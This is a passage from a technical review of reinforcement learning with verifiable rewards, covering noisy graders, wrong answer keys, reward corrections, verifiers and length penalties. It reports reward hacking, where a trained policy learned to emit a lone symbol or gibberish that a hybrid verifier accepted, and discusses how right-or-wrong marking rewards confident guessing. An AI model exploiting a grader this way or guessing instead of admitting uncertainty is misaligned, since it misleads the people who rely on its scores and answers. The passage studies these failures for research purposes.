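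Systematic false positives are more dangerous, because the model can learn to trigger them. Besides the keyword graders described earlier, Egashira and colleagues tested one that accepted any answer within 10% of the true value. Soon almost every answer earned full reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from, and OLMo stalled at 54.3%. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value did more damage, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers, because it steadily pushed the model to guess too high or too low.

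### Why an average can hide a reversal

J is an average over answers, and usually over questions, so a grader with a high J can still reward wrong answers over right ones on particular questions.

The clearest case is the earlier answer key that has 12 where the true answer is 21. If a model's eight answers are 21 five times, 12 once and other wrong numbers twice, the 12 gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others, including the five correct ones, gets −0.38. If 90% of a dataset's questions are graded perfectly and the other 10% have a key like this one, the average J is still about 0.87, but more training only strengthens the error on that 10%.

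The harm depends on which wrong answer is in the key. If the model never produces that answer, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The key does harm when its answer is a mistake the model already tends to make.

The reversed questions in the experiment by Lv and colleagues differed from this in two ways. Every wrong answer earned the same reward, so the model had no single mistake to converge on. The model would also normally have seen each question no more than once, because the 150 training steps plotted, at a batch size of 128, cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. Both differences probably made the reward errors less harmful.

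An average also fails to predict the outcome when a language model is the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Yan and colleagues in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If errors had been random and right and wrong answers equally common, 81% accuracy would give a J of 0.62, well inside the range where learning should succeed.

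### Training on a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the harmful kind of key directly. They took the supposedly wrong labels described earlier, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers, and removed the ones that were correct. This left 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. They trained the same model on these problems for three passes and compared it with a model trained on correct keys.

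The model trained with wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC competition, and 10.0 lower on problems from AIME, a harder competition. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no level below which errors were harmless.

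During training, the model with wrong keys earned 149% more reward on average than the model with correct keys, because its own mistakes were easier for it to reproduce than the right answers were to find. Its choices also became less varied. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation-bias loop, in which rewards for familiar mistakes make the model search less for better answers. They also gave each model several attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, the model with wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME, against 1,343 for the model with correct keys.

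Training did even more damage when each reference answer was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Such a key will rarely match any answer, so most groups should produce no update. But when one answer in a group of 16 matches by accident, it is almost always wrong, and its advantage is +3.87. Reinforcing these wrong answers may be enough to explain the fall.

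Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) were wrong. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is the study's most practically relevant result because the errors were already in the dataset, rather than introduced for the experiment.

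In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, but their results look milder. With up to 30% of keys wrong, most models scored close to those trained on correct keys. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models got worse on the same subjects when 50% or more were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems that pretraining rarely covers.

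The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang measured the gap from a model trained on correct keys, while the 70% figure refers to models that still improved on their starting point. Some of the replacement keys may also have been right, since Rahman and colleagues needed a checker to decide which of the model's answers were wrong. Relying on a checker is also how correct labels got into the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

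Rahman and colleagues found that, on mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong keys as with correct ones, so the model was fitting whatever answers the key contained. Its written reasoning often did not support its final answer, even when the answer was right. They then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. With 70% of keys wrong, this model improved substantially, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not improve. Tolerance of wrong keys depends heavily on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning and is not a fixed trait of the Llama or Qwen family.

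### The dispute over spurious rewards

Rewards unrelated to correctness have a J of zero and should teach a model nothing on average. Shao and colleagues reported an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Training with answer keys that were supposedly all wrong raised it by up to 24 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

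Zhu and Kang partly explain the gain from wrong keys. They cleaned the dataset used in this study, so some of its supposedly wrong keys were right. Even after cleaning, training on wrong keys worked as well as rewarding format alone, so some of the gain must come from learning how to present an answer. Neither point explains the gain from random rewards, for which there are three main explanations.

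Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping. GRPO stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion, for example 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, but this limit can tilt them towards what the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in a code-like style, which happens to work well on these problems. But Rad and colleagues show that clipping has only a small effect when updates are small. According to calculations in a later study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the bias is too weak to carry a useful signal.

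*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives contamination as the cause, meaning that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* then trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Accurate rewards improved it well beyond its starting ability, while random and incorrect rewards gave either no improvement or small, unstable gains.

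The remaining explanation is that uninformative rewards help any model that is already good at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles. Random rewards did not help Llama on mathematics, but they improved both models on two types of logic puzzle that the models were already good at. Neither model improved on difficult puzzles. Llama's gains are hard to attribute to memorised MATH-500 problems, so contamination of that benchmark cannot be the whole explanation.

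These explanations can all be partly true. Contamination can make a model strong at a task, and clipping can help training bring out that strength. The experiments used different prompts, models and clipping rules, and Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. Random rewards also don't reliably help Qwen models. They raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 0.6 points in the programming experiment, and training failed when Lv and colleagues reversed half the questions for Qwen-2.5-7B.

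The dispute affects how strong the evidence for noise tolerance is. We can conclude that a model learned something from a faulty grader's rewards only if it improves more on unseen problems than it does with random or format-only rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

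## Can training be protected from a grader that rejects correct answers?

Trainers can only partly protect training from a grader that rejects correct answers. They can adjust rewards to allow for the grader's error rates, or have a second checker review the answers the grader rejected. Each approach has typically added a few points of accuracy, but neither helps when the answer key is wrong.

Some grading errors do so little harm that trainers can leave them uncorrected. In the programming experiments mentioned earlier, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that reversing every verdict in 20% of groups lowered scores by less than 1 point and reversing 30% lowered them by about 2, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Reversing a group's verdicts flips the sign of each advantage, so the average update still points in the right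 direction if fewer than half the groups are reversed. The study did not test any correction, so it cannot show whether one would have recovered the loss.

### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with a number that equals the true reward on average. In the form that El Mansouri and colleagues use, where *b* is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and J is the share of right answers it accepts minus *b*,

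corrected reward = (reward − b) ÷ J.

For the grader that accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. The corrected reward is (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for an accepted answer and (0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = −1/6 for a rejected one. A right answer averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1/6 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 1/6 = 0, just as they would with a perfect grader. The correction fixes only these averages, so a right answer that the grader rejects still gets −1/6.

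Dividing by J also makes the reward noisier, because it divides the variance by J². For a right answer here, the variance becomes 0.21 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.58. If the grader accepted 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, J would be 0.1. An accepted answer would earn 5.5, a rejected one would earn −4.5, and the variance for a right answer would be almost 25. The standard deviation would then be about five times the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which is what the model has to learn from.

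GRPO cancels the correction unless trainers change the algorithm. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so replacing 1 and 0 with 1.5 and −1/6 leaves every advantage unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues either omit the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

Without the division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If the error rates are the same for every question, this gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty but does not change which answers training favours. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction in Cai and colleagues' study as effectively a change in learning rate.

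The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the answers so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with accurate rewards. One such weighting gives each accepted answer the false-negative rate, here +0.3, and each rejected answer that rate minus one, here −0.7. Right answers then average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. Training makes wrong answers less likely, and right answers gain the probability that wrong ones lose. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the average update, and the weights stay small even if J is close to zero. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

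Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that it rechecks about a tenth of them. For example, if the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, the model might recheck 40 of the rejected answers and judge 10 of them correct. That implies that the checker wrongly rejected about 100 of 700 correct answers, a false-negative rate of about 14%, provided that the 600 acceptances and the model's verdicts are right.

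Gupta and Joshi report that when simulated false negatives depended on the answer's format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found their largest gain with a real reward model, 6.7 points, when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on school-level word problems with the reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

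Smaller gains are hard to tell from chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the backward correction with ordinary GRPO normalization, which should cancel it exactly, but the score fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with another. They interpret the fall as evidence that the correction also needs the adjusted standard deviation, but by their own argument the corrected and uncorrected runs had the same advantages. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same tests are within that range of variation. In simulations with known error rates, one corrected model scored 71.0%, above the 65.7% it reached with accurate rewards, and removing bias cannot explain that difference.

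Both corrections assume that a checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. But real checkers reject intervals and answers written in words more often than plain numbers, so a single average error rate corrects too little on some questions and too much on others.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

If a second model rechecks every rejection, trainers can correct individual rewards instead of averages. This suits rule-based mathematics checkers because they rarely accept wrong answers, so only their rejections need rechecking.

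Xu and colleagues built TinyV to protect training from a grader that rejects correct answers. TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. When Prime Verifier rejects an answer, TinyV receives the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". They also tried a version that reasoned before judging, but it was too slow. The table shows the accuracy of two models after training with each grader.

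| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

TinyV added an overhead of only 6% to training. But for Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. The average score on the other three benchmarks rose by just 0.2 points. These scores may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier also graded the final tests and could have rejected correct answers in forms that TinyV had rewarded. But Xu and colleagues trained on questions known to produce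 false negatives, so training on an ordinary dataset would probably produce a smaller gain.

Developers sometimes avoid the problem by training only on questions with easily checked answers. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 such questions from DeepScaleR, and it scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math. The model scored higher when trained on hard-to-check questions graded by Prime Verifier, with the grader's errors left uncorrected, although the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

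Huang and colleagues tested a similar hybrid, which sent the Hugging Face checker's rejections to a small reasoning model not specially trained for the job. With the hybrid, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with the rule-based checker alone, and training took 25.7% longer. More training did not close the gap. In general science, where that checker rejects far more correct answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points.

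### The price of accepting more answers

Because a second opinion can only turn rejections into acceptances, it never adds false negatives, but it can add false positives. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), when a model put four correct number pairs in four separate boxes, a strict rule-based checker rejected the answer and OpenAI's o3 accepted it. But o3 also gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct.

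Even a small rate of false positives can outweigh the benefit of rescuing correct answers. In the MATH-500 comparison described earlier, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and made no other errors (a J of 0.896), while the language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. If the model reviewed the checker's rejections with the same error rate, J would fall to 0.664 even if the model rescued every correct answer. To raise J, it would have to accept fewer than 10.4% of the wrong answers it reviewed.

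The rate can also rise during training as the policy learns what the second checker accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small reasoning model to verify answers, which improved both its precision and its recall on a fixed test set. Training with the fine-tuned model produced a score of 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the original model. After about 450 training steps, the reward surged while the true quality of the answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long runs of gibberish. A rule-based checker rejects such answers, but a hybrid then passes them to the model, which accepts them.

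Accuracy on a fixed set is thus a poor guide to how useful a verifier will be in training. Gupta and Joshi mention another verifier, xVerify, that was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. But xVerify resisted exploitation. It outputs only a verdict, with no written reasoning, and when Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. TinyV also outputs only a verdict, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported.

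Researchers disagree about whether to choose a verifier for its precision or its J. Gupta and Joshi cite Rad and colleagues for maximizing J and Plesner and colleagues for putting precision first. But Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiments establish no general preference. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter judge accepted over 90% of correct programs but had lower precision than a 30-billion-parameter judge. Training with the smaller judge peaked at a score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 with the larger one and 0.900 with real tests. This shows that high recall is not enough, but the judges may also have differed in other ways, and each graded a different policy's programs.

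When grading errors are random, which grader is better depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a strict grader accepts half of right answers and no wrong ones (J = 0.5), while a lenient grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones (J = 0.85). When 10% of the model's answers are right, GRPO's average advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 2.29 with the strict grader and 2.19 with the lenient one. When 90% are right, the gaps are 1.01 and 2.49. Precision matters most for a weak model, and the lenient grader is much better for a strong one. But if the policy learns to trigger the lenient grader's false positives, the share of wrong answers accepted can climb from 10% towards 100%, and J turns negative once that share passes 95%. A high J measured before training is therefore of little use without some evidence that the policy cannot exploit the grader's errors.

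### When the answer key is wrong

All of these repairs depend on the answer key being correct. If the key has 12 where the true answer is 21, the backward correction still gives 12 the higher reward, because it changes the reward values from 1 and 0 but keeps the reward for matching the key higher. A second checker that compares answers with the same key will also reject 21.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys taken from a model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction failed even with the true error rates, and only re-checking the labels worked. The average error rate was accurate in that test, but it did not show which questions had the wrong key.

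Re-checking every label is expensive. Wrong keys do the most damage when the model's answers sometimes match them, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also points out. A developer with a limited budget could therefore start with questions where some of the model's answers match the key and others agree on a different answer. This would miss questions where the model always makes the same mistake as the key. Finding those requires a source of answers independent of both the model and the key.

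## How can comparison within a training group push down a correct answer?

GRPO can push down a correct answer that the grader accepted if a second term in the reward, such as a length penalty, lowers the answer's total reward below its group's average. This happens most easily on questions the model already answers well.

With a plain right-or-wrong reward and a sound grader, comparison within the group never pushes down a correct answer. If a share *c* of the group's answers is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − c)/c), which is never negative. The advantage is +1 when half the answers are right and +0.26 when 15 of 16 are right. If every answer is right, there is no signal, as in any group with equal rewards.

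Developers add length penalties because reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models like DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3. A typical penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer according to its length and leaves the reward for wrong answers at zero.

### Four correct answers

Suppose a model answers a question four times, always correctly, and a length penalty leaves rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.11, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two longest answers less likely.

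Weakening the penalty doesn't help. At a tenth of the strength, the rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The differences between them and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay exactly the same.

*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a length penalty with only two levels. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. In a group of four correct answers, two short and two long, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two correct and two wrong answers would get the same advantages under a reward for correctness alone, so the update pushes down the longer correct answers as strongly as it would push down wrong ones.

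### Why easy questions are most exposed

Wrong answers protect correct ones by pulling the average down. If wrong answers earn 0 and each correct answer earns 1 minus its penalty, a correct answer has a negative advantage when its penalty exceeds the average penalty on correct answers by more than

(1 − c) × (1 − average penalty on correct answers).

If the average penalty among correct answers is 0.2 and half the group's answers are correct, a correct answer gets a negative advantage when its penalty exceeds that average by more than 0.4. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, the threshold falls to 0.05, and when all are correct, any excess is enough. Under the two-level penalty in *Think Twice*, if half the correct answers are short, every long correct answer gets a negative advantage once more than two-thirds of the group's answers are correct.

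In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) consider a group of 16 answers, 15 of them correct. Their method, GR³, multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + α × length/average length). They argue that however small α is, some correct answer in this group must fall below the group's average reward and so be pushed down. Strictly, this holds only if all 16 are correct, because with one wrong answer, a small enough α leaves every correct answer above the average. But at the α they chose, 0.33, a correct answer in this group falls below the average reward once it is about 27% longer than the average answer. In a group where half the answers are correct, it would have to be about five times the average length.

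The best-known example of a reversal uses a group in which half the answers are correct, and it depends on a very heavy penalty. Li, Chen and colleagues take three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. Under a published length-penalty formula, the correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 and the wrong ones receive 0, so the longest correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to about −0.17. These rewards imply a penalty weight of 1, but Li, Chen and colleagues used weights of 0.4 or less in their own training runs with that formula. At 0.4, the same answer would keep an advantage of about +0.69.

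They also applied six published penalties to a group of eight correct answers and two wrong ones. Each penalty gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage, and one penalty did this to six of the eight.

### When wrong answers score higher

A long correct answer can have a negative advantage even when its reward is higher than a wrong answer's. The problem is worse if the length penalty outweighs correctness, because the correct answer can then receive a lower reward than a wrong one. Under ShorterBetter, one of the six penalties, a correct answer of 6,400 tokens had an advantage of −2.53, while the two wrong answers, both short, had −0.35 and −0.28.

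Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, study composite rewards for models that write proofs in Lean. They show that if the correct proofs' average total reward is below the group's average, at least one correct proof must have a negative advantage. They also present this condition as necessary, but in the six-answer example one correct answer has a negative advantage even though the correct answers average 0.51 and the whole group averages 0.255. The condition holds only when wrong proofs average more than correct ones, which is a more serious fault because the scheme then penalizes correctness in expectation.

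The reward in their experiments allows this. It adds +1 or −1 for correctness and up to ±1 each for length and repetition. A long, repetitive but valid proof can therefore score close to −1, while a short failed proof without repetition scores close to +1.

Rewards with many levels are also more prone to reversals, because length can easily outweigh small differences in quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applied GR³ to stored responses and counted how often it reversed the sign of an advantage. The rate was 0.30% with two-level rewards and 11.73% with graded rewards. The count excludes advantages that were already zero, so the lower figure doesn't cover groups in which every response was correct.

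### What wrong answers do to the length comparison

Wrong answers also affect the standard against which GRPO judges length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, show that, with a penalty of γ per token on correct answers, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

(1 − c) − γ × (length − c × average length of correct answers).

If half the answers are correct and the correct ones average 2,000 tokens, the formula compares each correct answer with a baseline of 1,000 tokens, so a correct answer of average length counts as 1,000 tokens too long.

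This distortion shrinks the reward for a correct answer but doesn't by itself make it negative. For a correct answer of average length, the formula simplifies to (1 − c) × (1 − γ × average length), which is positive unless the length penalty is at least as large as the reward. When Peng and colleagues left the distortion in and kept the rest of their method, accuracy was 0.3 points higher on MATH-500 and 1.1 points lower on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The effect on length was clearer, with MATH-500 answers averaging 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248.

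### The cost in accuracy

Li, Lou and colleagues compared several ways of limiting answer length on a small reasoning model. In two runs, answers longer than a fixed cut-off earned no credit. Two others used a relative penalty based on how many standard deviations an answer's length was above its group's average.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH-500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
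| GRPO, no length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The cut-offs reduced accuracy on the hard problems of AIME, and the relative penalty reduced it on the easier ones of MATH-500. Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the drop on MATH-500 to answers to an easy question having similar lengths, so that a few extra tokens count as a large deviation. GRPO's own division probably made this worse, which would explain why a weight of only 0.01 still lowered accuracy by 11 points. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, one of these models wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

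A penalty proportional to length had a similar effect in experiments by Peng and colleagues. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, one model scored 76.1% with the penalty and 85.1% without it, and its answers shrank from 1,921 tokens to 421. On AIME 2025, it scored 23.3% with the penalty and 25.0% without it. The run without a penalty used a slightly different algorithm, so the penalty may not account for the whole gap.

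The drop in performance was smaller in theorem proving. Yan, Guo and colleagues' model proved 83.2% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, with the composite reward, against 84.8% with a plain reward. On PutnamBench, which is much harder, it solved 24 problems with the composite reward and 27 with the plain one.

### Keeping correct answers positive

The simplest fix is to replace any negative advantage on a correct answer with zero, as *Think Twice* recommends. The four correct answers then get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, 0 and 0. The model still learns to prefer the short ones, but more slowly, because training no longer pushes the long ones down directly. The advantages also no longer sum to zero, so an all-correct group now reinforces whatever the model already does.

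DRPO, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues, normalizes correct answers separately from wrong ones. It gives each correct answer a positive weight that depends on its length compared with other correct answers, and pushes down only wrong answers. With the strongest setting and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens get weights of about 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. DRPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average response by about 51%, from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy. An ordinary length penalty cut it by 38%, with a 7.1% loss.

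DRPO cannot push down a correct answer that is mostly padding, and it did not fully protect accuracy on hard questions. Li, Chen and colleagues use a score that adds the proportional cut in length and subtracts ten times any proportional loss in accuracy. At the strongest setting, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored −0.73 on AIME, which implies that it lost at least 7% of its accuracy there. The ordinary penalty's best score was −0.69.

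Yan, Guo and colleagues let only the proof checker decide the sign of the advantage, while length and repetition affect its size. Their model solved 31 PutnamBench problems with this rule, compared with 24 under the ordinary composite reward, although the two runs used different proportions of difficult training problems. The rule applies only when the share of correct proofs is below a threshold. The method returns to ordinary GRPO above that threshold, and correct proofs can again receive negative advantages.

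### Limiting the penalty

Another approach, *SmartThinker* (2026), keeps GRPO's comparison but limits the length penalty. For each group, it calculates the largest penalty weight that keeps every correct answer's advantage at or above zero. That weight is proportional to the share of wrong answers, so the method applies no length penalty when every answer is correct, even though shorter answers would be least risky on those questions.

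Li, Lou and colleagues protect only a correct answer of average length, by requiring its reward to be at least the group's average. They pick the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups early in training. Unusually long correct answers can still get a negative advantage. The condition fails in all-correct groups unless every answer has the same length, so they discard those groups. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on AIME 2024 with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens under ordinary GRPO. A length penalty therefore need not reduce accuracy, even on hard problems.

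### Dropping the division

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the four correct answers get advantages of +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The signs are the same as with the division, because the standard deviation is positive. But the push against a long correct answer is now proportional to the penalty, so a penalty a tenth as strong gives a push a tenth as large. In the ten-answer test of Li, Chen and colleagues, the one method that skips the division gave its longest correct answer −0.02 and each wrong answer −0.72.

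Dividing by the group's standard deviation is still useful because it gives extra weight to rare successes. When one answer in 16 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for a right answer in a half-right group. Without the division, the advantages are +0.94 and +0.5, so success on a hard question stands out much less.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a 4,000-token cut-off, this recovered about 3 points on AIME 2024 at roughly the same response length. After further changes, they reported 55.6%, against 55.4% for the original model, and concluded that the usual loss of accuracy came from the optimization method, not the penalty. Later tests of the released model did find a loss, from 52.4% to 49.5% in Li, Lou and colleagues and from 55.1% to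 50.6% in *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### When a long correct answer should lose probability

Developers could object that this is not a fault, because a short correct answer is better than a long one and training should favour it. On this view, a negative advantage only means that the group contained a better answer. This defence is fair when the model can answer just as reliably with less text.

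Wu and colleagues apply a penalty only when every answer in a group is correct, cutting off any answer more than three standard deviations longer than the average. A cut-off answer normally loses its final result and scores zero, which in their groups of 32 would give it an advantage of −5.57. The cuts affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, but average length on AIME 2024 fell from 6,879 to 5,151 tokens, and accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 51.5% without the cuts. When they also cut outliers in groups containing wrong answers, accuracy was 47.8%. Training collapsed when they cut at one or two standard deviations.

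The defence fails when the model needs the extra length to get the answer right. Suppose that on a hard question, long attempts succeed 60% of the time and short ones 35%, and that a long correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. Long attempts then average 0.30 and short ones 0.35, so training moves the model towards short attempts and its accuracy falls towards 35%. On an easy question where the success rates are 98% and 96%, the same penalty lowers accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

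In the hard case, training can favour short attempts over long ones even if no correct answer has a negative advantage. If the model makes equal numbers of long and short attempts, a long correct answer earns 0.5, which is above the average reward of 0.325. Long attempts are still discouraged overall because the negative advantages of the failed ones outweigh the reduced positive advantages of the successful ones. Fixes that only keep correct answers from having negative advantages cannot prevent this, which may be why DRPO still lost accuracy on AIME.

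Weakening the penalty on harder questions does address this problem. If the penalty in this example were multiplied by the overall success rate of 47.5%, long attempts would earn about 0.46, more than short ones. Peng and colleagues combine this scaling with a comparison of length among correct answers only. Their model scored 26.5% on AIME 2025 with both. Removing the scaling lowered that score to 21.9%, the same as before training, but barely changed the MATH-500 score. In groups of eight and at the penalty strengths they tested, their method can push down a correct answer only when at least seven answers are right.

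Limiting a penalty to easy questions may not fully protect hard ones, because the same model answers both. Wu and colleagues tracked questions that a model always answered correctly. A plain reward gave no training signal on these questions, but the model's answers to them still grew longer during training, apparently because it had learned from harder questions to use words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to start another round of reasoning. A habit of answering briefly could spread from easy questions to hard ones in the same way. *Think Twice* attributes a decline during training to negative advantages on valid derivations of 1,200 to 3,000 tokens, and rules out the response length limit as the cause.

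## Why does right-or-wrong marking penalize "I don't know"?

Right-or-wrong marking gives a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" the same score of zero, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing and occasionally gains a point. Designers can remove this incentive by deducting marks for errors, or by having the model state how likely its answer is to be right and scoring that estimate. Training with either kind of reward has reduced confident errors. Telling a model about a penalty without training it on one has worked much less well.

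### Why guessing wins

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models' false statements originate in pretraining, and that later training fails to remove them because of how answers are marked. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while an abstention (saying "I don't know" or declining to answer) scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays at random is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores about 3 on 1,000 such questions, while a model that admits it doesn't know scores 0. Right-or-wrong marking therefore penalizes abstention in expectation, and a more accurate grader wouldn't change that.

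Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than a false answer.

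Right-or-wrong marking can reverse the ranking of two models when one abstains more often. In a later version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the instructions told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

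Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence which data, algorithms and models developers choose. That is plausible, but neither paper tests whether different marking would lead developers to build different models. In RLVR, marking affects training directly because the marks are the reward.

### A lucky guess in a group of eight

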